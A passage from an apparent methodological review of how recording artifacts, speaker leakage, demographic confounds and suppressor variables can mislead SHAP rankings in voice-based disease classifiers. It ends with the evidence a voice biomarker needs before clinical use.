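Classifying the silent parts of the original Pitt recordings gave almost perfect accuracy. Cleaning the audio reduced this to 63.1% but hardly changed the Mandarin results, which suggests that the Pitt recordings of patients and controls have different background noise. A model trained only on the participants' speech also predicted their diagnoses from the interviewer's speech with 83.1% accuracy. The same test on the Mandarin data gave only 64.1%, so the Pitt result may not be due only to interviewers talking differently to people with dementia.

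The problem also affects the kind of model that researchers usually explain with SHAP. Liu and colleagues computed the 6,373 ComParE features from the silent clips, and an XGBoost model using them reached 83.8% accuracy. A SHAP bar plot of that model would list ordinary acoustic features and would not show that the clips contained no speech.

Liu and colleagues treated a score of about 60% on silence as an ordinary result. Gauder, Riera and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets*, tested the ADReSSo data more closely, repeating the cross-validation with 50 random seeds. Classifiers that used only the non-speech parts reached an average AUC of up to 0.66, both with MFCCs and with wav2vec 2.0, so the organisers' cleaning had not removed the shortcut.

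File compression may be part of the cause. The original files are MP3s, and 16 of the 77 control recordings use a bit-rate mode that no patient's recording uses. The two modes leave different levels of background noise. A model that identified those 16 recordings perfectly and scored the rest at random would have an AUC of about 0.60. Gauder and colleagues could identify the mode from frequencies between 14 and 16 kHz. Their classifiers received no audio above 8 kHz, so they could have detected the mode only from a related difference at lower frequencies.

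The researchers found a stronger effect in a Spanish-language dataset from Chile, where non-speech audio gave an AUC of 0.75. The recordings came in several file formats, and 16 of 21 patients had recordings with a low sampling rate of 11,025 Hz, compared with 2 of 18 controls. Predicting Alzheimer's from a low sampling rate alone would be right for 32 of the 39 people (82%). Converting all files to the same rate did not remove the shortcut, probably because the rate correlates with other properties of the recording device. Removing noise didn't help on its own either, but removing it after normalising loudness brought the AUC close to chance.

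### Five clinical speech collections

In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) looked for the same problem in five widely used collections: DAIC-WOZ (depression, 275 people), TORGO (dysarthria, 15), Neurovoz (Parkinson's, 112), MDVR-KCL (Parkinson's, 37) and UCLASS (stuttering, 128). Everyone in UCLASS stutters, so the classifier for that collection had to predict whether each recording was made in a clinic or at University College London.

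The researchers trained the same gradient boosting classifier on the first second of each recording, on the full recording and on the non-speech parts joined together. They repeated everything after running a noise-removal program, and they used three sets of features. About 80% of the speakers were in the training set and 20% in the test set, with no overlap. These are the results for the 88 eGeMAPS features:

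| Collection | First second | Full | Silence | Full, denoised | Silence, denoised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TORGO | 0.82 | 0.82 | **0.90** | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| DAIC-WOZ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| UCLASS (site) | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| MDVR-KCL | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Neurovoz | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.48 |

The scores are weighted F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms for each class, then average the class scores, weighted by class size. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5 with two classes of equal size.

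On TORGO, classifiers scored better on silence than on full recordings with all three feature sets. They also did well on the first second, which contains no speech in 85% of TORGO recordings. On UCLASS, classifiers predicted the recording site from silence with a score of up to 0.89, so the features contain information about where the recording was made.

The other collections give weaker evidence. In DAIC-WOZ, 24% of the participants are depressed. A classifier that labelled everyone "not depressed" would score about 0.66 on a test set with that mix, which is also the eGeMAPS score for silence. In MDVR-KCL, full recordings scored 0.15 higher than silence.

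Neurovoz provides the best evidence against a pure shortcut. It reports using the same equipment and conditions for everyone. After denoising, the classifier scored 0.48 on silence, no better than guessing, and 0.71 on full recordings, so it probably did use speech. But it had scored 0.68 on silence before denoising, so the original recordings may also contain a background cue.

All these scores are uncertain because the test sets are so small. TORGO's has about three speakers. A classifier that gave each speaker one label at random would get all three right one time in eight, so one or two unusual recording sessions could explain the gap between 0.90 and 0.82. MDVR-KCL has about seven test speakers, and its silence scored 0.52 with the ComParE features before denoising and 0.87 after. There is no obvious reason why removing noise from silence would help so much, and the jump may be chance.

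Silence can also contain real signs of illness, because people with dysarthria often speak slowly and pause for longer. One of the eGeMAPS features is the average length of unvoiced stretches, and when all pauses are joined into one clip, this feature could measure total pause time. That can't fully explain the TORGO result, because wav2vec 2.0, which has no such feature, also scored 0.90 on silence.

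### What SHAP showed on TORGO

Jouaiti and Ma computed SHAP values for the TORGO models that used eGeMAPS. The top features were measures of loudness. This ranking is clinically plausible because dysarthria can make speech too loud or too quiet, but recorded loudness also depends on the distance to the microphone and on the recording level.

The researchers therefore scaled all recordings to the same average energy and trained the models again. The score for full recordings hardly changed (from 0.82 to 0.83), and the score for silence was still 0.92, but the top features were now the variability of the first formant (the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, which depends on how far the jaw is open) and the variability of the third MFCC.

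The new ranking looks more like a description of dysarthria, which affects how people move the jaw and tongue. However, the silence score shows that the recordings still contained a cue unrelated to speech, so the new ranking isn't enough to conclude that normalisation fixed the problem. We also can't tell from the ranking whether the full-recording model used that cue. Normalisation can even create such a cue, because scaling up a quiet voice also scales up the background noise, which makes the pauses louder in recordings of people with weak voices.

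Jouaiti and Ma also found that the important features differed a lot between models trained on full recordings, on only the first seconds, and on silence. They take this as a sign that the models don't rely on stable clinical characteristics. That conclusion is too strong, because a model trained on silence has to use different features from one trained on speech, whether or not there is a shortcut.

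### Recognising the speaker

With a recording-wise split, a classifier can do well by recognising the speaker. Tougui, Jilbab and El Mhamdi measured this effect in *Impact of the Choice of Cross-Validation Techniques* (2021), using data from mPower, a study in which people with and without Parkinson's recorded a held "aaah" on their phones. They selected two recordings each from 2,463 people and matched the groups by age and sex.

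A support vector machine reached about 74% accuracy in cross-validation that split the data by recording, and 62% to 63% when the split was by speaker. The researchers also tested it on a third of the speakers, whom they had set aside. Its accuracy on them was only a little above 50%, about 20 points below the recording-wise estimate and about 10 points below the speaker-wise one. Two recordings per person were enough to inflate the recording-wise estimate, and the Oxford data have more per person.

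The mistake is common. Tougui and colleagues cite a review by Saeb and co-authors in which 45% of 62 studies had used recording-wise cross-validation.

A speaker-wise split doesn't guarantee a meaningful result either. In *Stacked Ensemble Learning for Classification of Parkinson's Disease Using Telemonitoring Vocal Features*, Omodunbi, Olawade and colleagues (2025) trained a combination of classifiers on 22 speakers from the Oxford data and tested it on the other nine. It classified 77.8% of the nine correctly, which the researchers describe as a realistic result. But seven of the nine had Parkinson's, so always answering "Parkinson's" would have been just as accurate. When scored by recording, the model did somewhat better than always answering "Parkinson's" (84.7% against 76.3%).

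Speaker identity can also affect the SHAP ranking. Yan, Simons and Urovi (2026), in *Speaker-Disentangled Remote Speech Detection of Asthma and COPD Exacerbations*, used daily recordings made over three months by people with asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) to tell stable days from flare-ups. The AUC was 0.89 with a recording-wise split of 8,704 recordings from 56 people, and 0.62 with a speaker-wise split.

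The split is not the only cause of this gap, because the speaker-wise test used only 21 people, each with equal numbers of stable and flare-up recordings. The other people in the larger dataset had recordings from only one state, so a model could classify those recordings correctly by identifying the speaker.

Yan and colleagues then trained a model that was penalized for containing information about who was speaking, and compared its mean absolute SHAP values with those of an ordinary model. In the speaker-wise test, the penalty lowered the values for jitter and the first and third formants, and raised those for loudness and the timing of voiced segments. The researchers conclude that the first group identifies speakers and the second reflects breathing problems. However, both models had an AUC of 0.60, so relying more on the supposedly clinical features didn't improve detection.

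They also interpret jitter inconsistently. Its SHAP bar became longer in the recording-wise test, which they attribute to jitter helping the model recognise speakers who are in both the training and test sets, although the penalty should have discouraged that. The bar also became longer when the task was to tell asthma from COPD, but there they interpret jitter as a sign of disease. Either interpretation may be right, but the SHAP values don't favour either.

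### Age, sex and recruitment

Parkinson's mostly affects older people, while volunteers for a phone study are often younger. In 2023, Brenner, van Alen and colleagues, in *Classification of Parkinson's Disease from Voice*, tested how much of the accuracy on mPower data comes from such differences. They removed recordings until the two groups had the same size and similar age and sex distributions. To check that the smaller dataset wasn't causing the loss, they also removed recordings at random. These are the accuracies of a support vector machine with one of their four feature sets:

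| Data | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| All data, split by recording | 83.2% |
| All data, split by person | 71.3% |
| Random half | 70.2% |
| Balanced half | 61.4% |
| Random fifth | 67.8% |
| Balanced fifth | 56.2% |

Balancing lowered accuracy by about 9 points with half of the data and 12 points with a fifth. Some of this drop occurred because the original groups were unequal in size. A model could be right more than half the time by favouring the larger group, and balancing removed that advantage too. Even so, 56% is close to guessing, and a SHAP ranking of the 83% model would mostly describe something other than Parkinson's.

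A difference in sex ratio may similarly explain why the patients in the Oxford data have a lower average pitch than the healthy speakers. If men average 120 Hz and women 210 Hz, a group that is 72% men would average 145 Hz, like the patients, and a group that is 31% men would average 182 Hz, like the healthy speakers, even if the disease had no effect on pitch. The dataset has no column for sex, so a researcher who uses only that file can't check or correct for this.

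Age and sex often rank high when a model receives them as inputs. In the dementia study by Tran and colleagues, age was the top feature for dementia. In *Automated Dysphagia Screening Using Noninvasive Neck Acoustic Sensing*, Chng, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect swallowing problems from neck sounds in 49 patients, and age and sex were among the influential features in the SHAP analysis. The researchers see this as a reason to combine demographics with sound, but adding age and sex had not substantially improved performance in their preliminary tests with other sound representations.

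Matching groups by age doesn't always remove age from the ranking. Idrisoglu and Behrens (2026), in *Use of machine learning and voice for multiclass classification*, trained a model to distinguish Parkinson's, COPD and healthy voices. The four groups' average ages were between 70 and 72, yet age was the top feature for healthy speakers and ranked high for both diseases. Age is the same in all of a person's recordings, so it may have ranked high because it helped the model memorise the 72 people in the training data. The model's accuracy was 98% on validation recordings, some of them from people in the training data, and 84% on new people.

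Recruitment can create a shortcut that is harder to notice. For *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) collected recordings from 67,842 people in the UK with a laboratory test result, 23,514 of them positive. Their best classifier reached an AUC of 0.846, and 75 of the 93 published studies they reviewed had also reported scores above 0.75.

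Most people in the national testing programme got tested because they had symptoms. This made the link between symptoms and infection much stronger among the participants (a correlation of 0.66) than in the general population (0.15). A classifier could therefore do well by detecting a cough or a hoarse voice, whatever the cause. When the researchers tested their classifier on infected and uninfected people matched for age, sex and symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.619. They suspect that unmeasured differences, such as the recording environment, explain part of the remaining performance.

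They also simulated screening in the general population. A model that used only reported symptoms, age and sex had an AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.733 for the audio model. Combining the two models gave 0.787, a small gain. The results on another research group's dataset were similar, with 0.79 for symptoms and 0.68 for audio.

### When a ranking reveals the problem

A SHAP ranking can sometimes reveal a data error. In *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management*, Grout, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained a model on US health records to predict who would be diagnosed with high blood pressure in the next three years. They meant to exclude everyone already taking medication for it, but some blood pressure drugs ranked high by SHAP value. The patients taking them evidently had the condition already. Their records lacked the diagnosis code, and misspelled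 or miscoded drug names had let them through the filter.

The researchers removed these patients and retrained the model. The AUC fell only from 0.924 to 0.922, so they probably wouldn't have noticed the error from the model's performance.

The ranking was useful here because the shortcut had its own clearly named feature, and the clinicians who reviewed the list knew it shouldn't be there. Age in a list of acoustic features is equally easy to spot. Loudness on TORGO is harder to judge, because a reader has to know that both microphones and dysarthria affect it.

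Most acoustic shortcuts have no feature of their own. A microphone's effect, for example, is spread over many features. MFCCs are especially likely to carry such effects because the spectrum reflects the room and the device as well as the voice. Gauder and colleagues' classifiers detected Alzheimer's from MFCCs of non-speech audio, but a SHAP plot would show the same feature names (MFCC 3, MFCC 4) for a model that used only the voice.

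In the study by Idrisoglu and Behrens, MFCCs led the rankings for both Parkinson's and COPD, and the model did not classify any Parkinson's test recordings as COPD. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model detects patterns specific to each disease. But all the Parkinson's recordings came from English speakers in mPower, and all the COPD recordings came from Swedish speakers in another study. A model could therefore avoid confusing the diseases by detecting differences between the datasets. The healthy group included people from both datasets, so the dataset alone could not identify healthy speakers, but each disease was still tied to one dataset. The researchers acknowledge that language may explain part of the result.

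Features with a clear physiological meaning can also reflect the recording. Gauder and colleagues point out that background noise makes software misjudge pitch, often by a factor of two. If patients were recorded in a noisier room than controls, their pitch would seem to jump more, and pitch variability would rank high. A reader could easily mistake this for poor control of the vocal folds.

### Controls that can detect a shortcut

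**A silence baseline** takes little extra work when the original sound is available:

1. Remove the speech with a voice activity detector, and listen to some of the clips, because detectors miss faint speech.
2. Compute the same features and train the same type of classifier, with the same speaker-wise splits as for the full recordings.
3. Repeat this with many different splits, and compare the scores with those of the full recordings and of always choosing the larger group.

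A high score on the silent parts of recordings is a warning, but a chance-level score doesn't rule out differences in recording conditions. Gauder and colleagues note that these differences may be more noticeable during speech than in silence. For example, a microphone that weakens high frequencies changes a voice much more than it changes a quiet pause. The test also doesn't work for jitter or pitch, because silence has neither, and researchers can't run it on the Oxford file, which contains only computed features, not audio.

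Researchers can also measure suspected shortcuts directly. *XPPG-PCA* (2025), a study of automatic ratings of speech severity, checks the signal-to-noise ratio, duration and speech rate of each recording. These measurements can be ambiguous. Cancer of the mouth or larynx changes the energy of the speech, so the estimated signal-to-noise ratio can reflect the illness as well as the room. Duration depends partly on speech rate and partly on how much silence there is at the end of the file.

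**Matching** means choosing patients and controls with the same distribution of age, sex and other known differences. A matched test set can reveal inflated performance, as in the COVID-19 study, but it doesn't correct the SHAP ranking. Suppose a model has learned that signs of an old voice suggest illness. Ages still vary within each group of a matched test set, so the voice features that reflect age still affect the model's output and rank high. To correct the ranking, the researcher has to train the model on matched data as well, which often means discarding most of the recordings. Matching also can't remove differences that nobody measured.

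Testing at a second site shows whether the model works on other equipment and other people. Grout and colleagues trained a diabetes model without data from Maryland. Its AUC was 0.92 in the rest of the country and 0.83 in Maryland. This drop doesn't prove the model relied on a shortcut, because Maryland patients had shorter records and a higher rate of diabetes. A good result at a second site can also mislead if both sites recorded patients in a clinic and controls at home.

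When the recordings for two diseases come from different datasets, a useful check is to train a classifier to tell the healthy speakers of the two datasets apart. If it does this easily, differences between the datasets could also explain how the model tells the diseases apart.

Gauder and colleagues advise against using any acoustic features unless the recording conditions were strictly controlled. They recommend working from transcripts or manual annotations instead, or collecting new recordings under controlled conditions.

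## What can the ranking say about the disease itself?

Suppose a classifier has none of the problems described so far. It predicts well for new speakers, its ranking barely changes when researchers repeat the study, and the patients and healthy volunteers spoke into the same microphone in the same room. Its SHAP ranking is then a good description of the classifier. The disease is further away, as the order of causes shows:

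disease → voice → acoustic features → prediction

Parkinson's disease makes the vocal folds vibrate less regularly, which raises jitter, and high jitter raises the classifier's predicted probability of disease. SHAP measures only the last of these effects, by changing the classifier's inputs and recording its outputs.

Suppose a speech therapist coaches a patient to hold a steadier note. The patient's jitter falls from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the classifier's output falls from 0.80 to 0.60. The SHAP value for jitter falls too, which correctly explains the lower output, but the patient has the same disease as before. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that treating a symptom can change a model's output without affecting the underlying condition.

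Age, smoking, colds and other factors also affect the voice. If they differ between patients and healthy speakers, they become shortcuts for the classifier. Even if they don't differ, they can put features into the ranking that have no link to the disease.

### A useful feature that is unrelated to the disease

Take a disease that adds breath noise to the voice. The microphone picks up this disease noise D together with room noise R, so the measured noise is M = D + R. A second feature, taken from the silence before the person speaks, records R alone. Rooms vary from one recording to the next, but equally for patients and healthy people, so room noise isn't a shortcut. The best model for estimating the disease noise subtracts one feature from the other:

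$$f = M - R = D$$

This model predicts D exactly. If D and R are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, a model using only M could explain just half of the variation in D. The interventional SHAP values for the full model are M and −R, with mean absolute values of 1.13 for measured noise and 0.80 for room noise. A beeswarm plot would show high room noise on the left, as if a noisy room were evidence against the disease.

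Room noise can even rank first. If the dataset includes two nearly identical versions of measured noise and the model gives half the weight to each, their bars are 0.56 each, and the bar for room noise is 0.80.

Room noise is a suppressor variable here. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes how popular explanation methods treat such a variable in a two-feature classification problem. Interventional SHAP, conditional SHAP and permutation importance all gave it credit.

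In the noise example, conditional SHAP shortens the bars to 0.63 for measured noise and 0.28 for room noise. Room noise still gets some credit because it carries information about the disease once the measured noise is known. Among recordings with the same measured noise, a quieter room means more of the noise came from the speaker.

Ordinary features can be suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women. In a voice version of this example, healthy men speak at 120 Hz and healthy women at 210 Hz, and an illness that is equally common in both raises the pitch of those who have it by 20 Hz. The best model subtracts 90 Hz from women's pitch. With equal numbers of men and women, and of ill and healthy speakers, pitch and sex both have a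 SHAP bar of 45 Hz, although the illness moves the output by only 10 Hz either way and sex is unrelated to the illness. A clinician who sees sex tied for first place could easily conclude that the illness is more common in one sex.

### Is a suppressor important?

Room noise is important to the model, which explains half as much of the variation without it. The 0.80 is correct as a description of the model, and someone deciding which measurements to keep should keep room noise.

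Wilming and colleagues accept influence on the model's decision as one meaning of importance, but distinguish it from a statistical relation to the target. They argue that explanations should highlight only features that are statistically related to the target, because readers assume that "important" features are. They tested SHAP and other methods on synthetic images in which they knew which pixels were related to the class. Most of the methods couldn't distinguish those pixels from suppressors, which help the model predict the class but have no statistical relation to it themselves.

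Their requirement is too strict for explaining how a model works, but it is a sensible minimum for calling a feature a disease marker. Meeting it is not enough, because shimmer that rises with age would meet it in any study whose patients are older than the controls.

Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In the noise example, the output equals the disease noise, so it doesn't vary with room noise. If someone switches on a fan, both features rise and the output stays the same. Interventional SHAP still gives room noise a long bar because it changes the room noise while holding the measured noise fixed, which a fan can't do.

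A simple check is to compare each feature separately with the diagnosis. In the noise example, the correlation with disease noise is 0.71 for measured noise and 0 for room noise. The "pattern" method for linear models is similar. It computes each feature's covariance with the model's output, and in the analysis by Wilming and colleagues it gave the suppressor a value of exactly zero.

The check can miss features that are informative only in combination. For example, two independent signs might each occur in half of people, with an illness present exactly when one sign occurs without the other. Either sign alone leaves the probability of illness at 50%, but knowing both tells you whether the illness is present. A feature that ranks high but has no relation to the diagnosis on its own could therefore be a suppressor or half of such a pair, and the ranking doesn't show which.

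### Shapley values that use causal knowledge

To separate these cases, a researcher needs to know what causes what. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows why with a simulated diabetes test. Blood glucose rises with diabetes, but also with the carbohydrates in a breakfast that the patient should have skipped. With ordinary Shapley values, a large breakfast counts as evidence against diabetes because it offers another explanation for a high reading. Glucose and measured noise are both colliders, meaning variables with two causes, and fixing the value of a collider creates a link between its causes.

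Several versions of Shapley values try to avoid this by using a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects:

- **Causal Shapley values**, from the 2020 paper of that name, define the payoff as the model's average output if someone set the known features by hand in the real world. Setting the room noise would also change the measured noise, which is why the result differs from interventional SHAP.
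- **do-Shapley** replaces the model's output with the target itself, here the disease noise. Its values show how the disease would change if someone set the features by hand.
- **cc-Shapley** also uses the target. It sets the other features by hand but only observes the feature whose importance it measures.

Applied to the noise example, they give these mean absolute values:

| Version | Measured noise | Room noise |
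| --- | --- | --- |
| Interventional SHAP | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0.63 | 0 |

Causal Shapley values still assign some importance to room noise because they explain the model, which subtracts the noise. Martin and Haufe found the same result for breakfast in the diabetes example.

The do-Shapley values are correctly zero because they measure how changing the acoustic features would affect the disease. Changing the features can't change the disease that causes them, as with the coached patient. A doctor looking for something to treat can therefore rule out every acoustic feature.

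Only cc-Shapley separates measured noise from room noise in the way a search for biomarkers needs. Setting the measured noise by hand makes it independent of the disease and the room, so room noise can't act as a clue to the disease. The drawback is that, unlike SHAP values, cc-Shapley values needn't add up to the prediction. With a disease noise of 1 and a room noise of 0, the prediction is 1, but the values are 0.75 and 0, which add up to only 0.75.

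Martin and Haufe tested cc-Shapley on simulated systems and on protein measurements whose causal diagram was already known. One protein, PKC, had a slightly positive relation to the target on its own. Ordinary Shapley values showed the relation as mixed or negative, while cc-Shapley showed it as positive.

A voice study would have trouble meeting the method's requirements. The diagram has to be correct, and no unmeasured variable may influence several of the measured ones. In the Oxford Parkinson's dataset, all five jitter columns come from the same vocal fold cycles, which have no column of their own. Computing exact cc-Shapley values also requires fitting models for every combination of a feature and a set of other features, and 22 columns give more than 46 million combinations.

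The results also depend on what the second feature represents in the diagram. In the table, it is the room noise itself. If it is only a meter reading, changing the reading doesn't change the noise, and the causal Shapley values return to 1.13 and 0.80.

### Does agreement with physiology confirm a ranking?

Many papers note that the top features fit what doctors already know about the disease and conclude that the model has learned real signs of it. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a meaningless ranking would also fit. If known physiology can explain 95% of sound rankings and 90% of meaningless ones, a match raises the odds that a ranking is sound by only about 6%.

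Parkinson's affects breathing, vocal fold vibration, articulation and speech melody, so it could explain a high ranking for loudness, jitter, formant or pitch features. It is hard to think of an acoustic feature that would count against the claim that the ranking reflects the disease.

Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multi-task Learning for Voice-Based Detection of Diverse Clinical Conditions*, studied nine disorders, including Parkinson's, asthma and laryngeal cancer. For each disorder, they trained a small neural network on 131 acoustic features and listed the five highest-ranked features by SHAP. They found that the lists fit the physiology of the disorders and concluded that this supports the biological validity of acoustic biomarkers.

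The researchers also offered explanations for models that had learned little. The asthma network had an AUC of 0.55, close to chance. One of its top features was the spectral centre of gravity, which the researchers link to airflow limitation. The laryngeal cancer network had an AUC of 0.58 on a test set with two cancer patients.

The researchers also explain one feature, slopeUV0-500, in two ways. They describe it once as a spectral slope at low frequencies and once as a reflection of the pitch contour in unvoiced segments. The second description is wrong in the same way as Tran and colleagues' description. But both led to a plausible account of the disease, so the plausibility can't have depended on what the feature measures.

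Piao and colleagues examined how specific the features are to each disease, which few studies do. The slope feature ranked in the top five for Parkinson's, for Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment, and for spasmodic dysphonia or laryngeal tremor. Cepstral peak prominence ranked in the top five for both Parkinson's and vocal fold paralysis. The researchers describe some of these shared features as somewhat universal signs of vocal disruption.

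The study had no healthy controls, so each network separated patients with one disorder from patients with others. If the slope were abnormal only in Alzheimer's, it could still help identify Parkinson's, because a normal slope would make Alzheimer's less likely. Two diseases can also share a top-five feature without changing it in the same way.

A ranking could fail a blind version of this test, in which voice clinicians would try to match the nine top-five lists, with the disorder names removed, to the disorders. Random guessing would match one list correctly on average. If the clinicians did no better, the fit with physiology would be no evidence that the lists reflect particular diseases.

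### MFCC-2 and the tongue

Explanations of why an MFCC ranks highly can go far beyond what the MFCC measures. *Longitudinal voice biomarker trajectory modelling for Parkinson's disease severity* (Johnson and Logeswari, 2026) used phone recordings from the mPower study to predict patients' scores on a questionnaire about daily activities such as dressing and walking. The second MFCC (MFCC-2) ranked first by mean absolute SHAP value, at 0.85, followed by shimmer (0.71) and jitter (0.66). Johnson and Logeswari explain MFCC-2 by tongue movements, which shift the second formant and become smaller as Parkinson's progresses.

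But the participants were holding an "aaah", during which the tongue should stay still. Johnson and Logeswari mention this and present the top rank as holding despite the task. It would be more natural to treat the still tongue as a reason to doubt the explanation.

MFCC-2 compares the energy at both ends of the frequency range with the energy in the middle, because its cosine curve completes one full cycle across the frequency bands. If the researchers count the overall energy term as the first coefficient, MFCC-2 compares low frequencies with high ones instead. Moving the tongue changes this balance, but so does a breathier voice, a different phone or a humming refrigerator, so the coefficient doesn't measure the tongue specifically. Piao and colleagues also found a version of the second MFCC among the top five features for airway stenosis, spasmodic dysphonia and vocal fold paralysis,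 and attributed this to changes in resonance from anatomical or vocal causes.

The tongue explanation can be checked against the ranking, because the model's inputs included the eGeMAPS set, which has direct measurements of the second formant. If tongue position were behind the result, this formant should rank high too, but it isn't among the top five features that Johnson and Logeswari discuss. Its absence isn't conclusive, because SHAP can divide importance unevenly between overlapping features. A better test would be to retrain the model without MFCC-2 and check whether the formant takes its place in the ranking.

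Johnson and Logeswari say that removing groups of features confirms the SHAP ranking, but none of their tests removed MFCC-2 alone. The model that used only MFCCs did worst, with an average error of 5.21 points instead of 2.74. They also describe the accuracy results by disease stage as coming from the 662-patient test set, but the patient counts in those results add up to all 4,412.

### Checking rankings against people

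Comparing a SHAP ranking with human judgement is better than explaining the ranking afterwards, because the ranking and the judgement can disagree. For *Disentangling Acoustic Cues in Alzheimer's Pathology and Perception*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 60 recordings of people describing a picture, half in Mandarin and half in Greek. Half of the speakers had Alzheimer's disease. Sixteen Chinese students listened to every recording and judged whether the speaker had it. Using the same 21 acoustic features, the researchers then trained one random forest to predict the diagnosis and another to predict the share of listeners who answered "Alzheimer's", and compared the two SHAP rankings.

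The rank correlation between the diagnostic model's feature ranking and the listener model's was 0.55. Both models relied on pauses and speed, but the diagnostic model gave more weight to jitter and the first formant, and the listener model gave more weight to speech rate and low pitch. The correlation was 0.54 for Mandarin speakers and 0.52 for women, but only 0.10 for Greek speakers and 0.06 for men. As He and colleagues acknowledge, the diagnostic model's rankings for Greek speakers and for men meant little, because it did no better than chance for those groups.

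A correlation of 0.55 is weaker support than it seems. Both models used the same 60 recordings, so a feature that hardly varied in them would rank low in both lists. The students had also read about the signs of Alzheimer's before they listened, so their judgments may reflect the medical literature. Rankings by absolute value also can't show whether the models disagree about the direction of a feature's effect. In a separate analysis, listeners were less likely to suspect Alzheimer's when shimmer was high, although researchers usually treat high shimmer as a sign of the disease.

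He and colleagues explain that result too, suggesting that a rough voice sounds tired or expressive. Listeners also suspected Alzheimer's more often when pitch varied more, although the disease is known for a monotonous voice. The researchers suggest that listeners treat any unusual melody as abnormal. Both explanations may be right. But if agreement with the literature is taken as support for a feature and disagreement is explained, comparing the feature with the literature can't produce evidence against it.

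Kim, Oh and colleagues used a stricter design in *Attribution-Based XAI for Dysarthria Assessment*. Their model rated the severity of dysarthria from rapid repetitions of syllables such as "pa" and "ka". They used SHAP values to sort six characteristics of each recording, such as syllable rate and pause length, into "superior", "adequate" or "needs improvement". Three speech therapists sorted the same characteristics by ear, and the SHAP categories matched theirs 74% of the time.

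The researchers also ran the comparison with the raw feature values, without SHAP, and these matched 68% of the time, so most of the agreement comes from the measurements themselves. A therapist can hear that a patient repeats syllables slowly, and the measured syllable rate shows the same thing. SHAP added 6 percentage points on average, but for average pause length it did worse than the raw values (46% against 56%).

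The therapists gave identical ratings in only about half the cases, and the researchers scored SHAP on those cases alone. Leaving out the disputed cases probably made the task easier. The results are useful evidence that the model's explanations resemble a therapist's description of a recording, but a therapist's description of slow speech isn't evidence about what made the speech slow.

Haufe and colleagues point out that experts can accept a wrong explanation because it looks familiar and reject a correct one because the pattern is new to them. A researcher who accepts a ranking only when it agrees with known physiology cannot use it to discover anything new about the disease.

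### Using a ranking to generate hypotheses

SHAP rankings are easiest to defend in medicine as a tool for discovery. In *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction*, Komatsu (2026) distinguishes machine learning for accurate prediction from exploratory machine learning, which looks for patterns that could become hypotheses. Komatsu lists SHAP among the exploratory tools and recommends using several models, reporting bootstrap intervals, and then testing the findings on independent data.

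Komatsu also argues that reviewers should judge exploratory studies by the stability and interpretability of their patterns instead of by predictive performance. This goes too far for SHAP, because a SHAP ranking explains a predictive model, and if the model can't predict, there is no pattern to interpret.

A ranking can support a claim beyond the model when the model's output is close to the true probability of illness given the features. A classifier trained to minimise log loss or the Brier score moves towards this probability as the training data grow. Explaining a classifier that has come close to it also explains, approximately, how the features relate to the illness. The claim then needs several conditions:

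- The model predicts well for new speakers, and its probabilities are accurate.
- The speakers resemble the people the claim is about, including their ages and the proportion who are ill.
- The uncertainty covers the choice of speakers as well as the training run.
- The SHAP version fits the claim. Two models that give the same outputs for all real voices have the same exact conditional SHAP values, but their interventional values can differ, because these also depend on artificial rows.

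Even then, the claim is about information, not causes. In the noise example, the model is perfect and conditional SHAP still gives room noise a bar of 0.28. The correct conclusion is that room noise helps identify the disease when combined with measured noise.

A good hypothesis names a feature and a direction, so that new data can contradict it. The random forest of Xu and colleagues suggests that the ratio of 11-point APQ to shimmer is higher in people with Parkinson's than in healthy people of the same age and sex. The Oxford data were not enough to confirm or refute this.

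Without using a classifier, a new study could test whether a highly ranked feature differs between patients and healthy people. If the groups differ by half a standard deviation, a study with about 64 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using the ranking to choose one feature to test produces fewer false positives than testing all 22.

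### What a voice biomarker needs

Confirming the hypothesis would show that the feature differs between two groups. A clinic that wants to use the feature for individual patients needs further evidence that a ranking cannot provide.

The measurement has to be repeatable. If a person's shimmer varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.008, two recordings have to differ by about 0.022 (2.77 standard deviations) before ordinary variation becomes an unlikely explanation. In the Oxford data, the average patient and the average healthy speaker differ by only 0.016. Comparing averages of four recordings, each made on a different day, would halve the threshold to 0.011. Researchers can measure this variation by recording people several times within a week or two, when the disease has hardly changed.

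A biomarker for Parkinson's also has to be specific to it, or at least distinguish it from the other conditions a doctor would consider. The comparison group should include people with other voice disorders as well as healthy people of the same age, because some features, such as RPDE and DFA, respond to many kinds of voice disorder.

Specificity matters most in screening, where few of the people tested have the disease. Suppose 1% of the people screened have Parkinson's, and a test detects 80% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else. About 7 in 100 of the people it flags would have the disease.

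The result also has to hold at other sites, with other microphones and other languages. The depression features of Zheng and colleagues, for example, did little better than chance on another dataset. For a fair test, researchers fix the feature, its direction and the cut-off before they see the new data. If they instead retrain the model at each site, they can find different useful features every time and still call each result a replication.

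To follow patients over time, a clinic needs a feature that changes as the disease progresses. A feature can separate mild from severe patients without changing much in any one person, for instance if the severe group happened to include more people with lifelong rough voices. Researchers can check whether a feature changes with the disease only by recording the same people over months or years.

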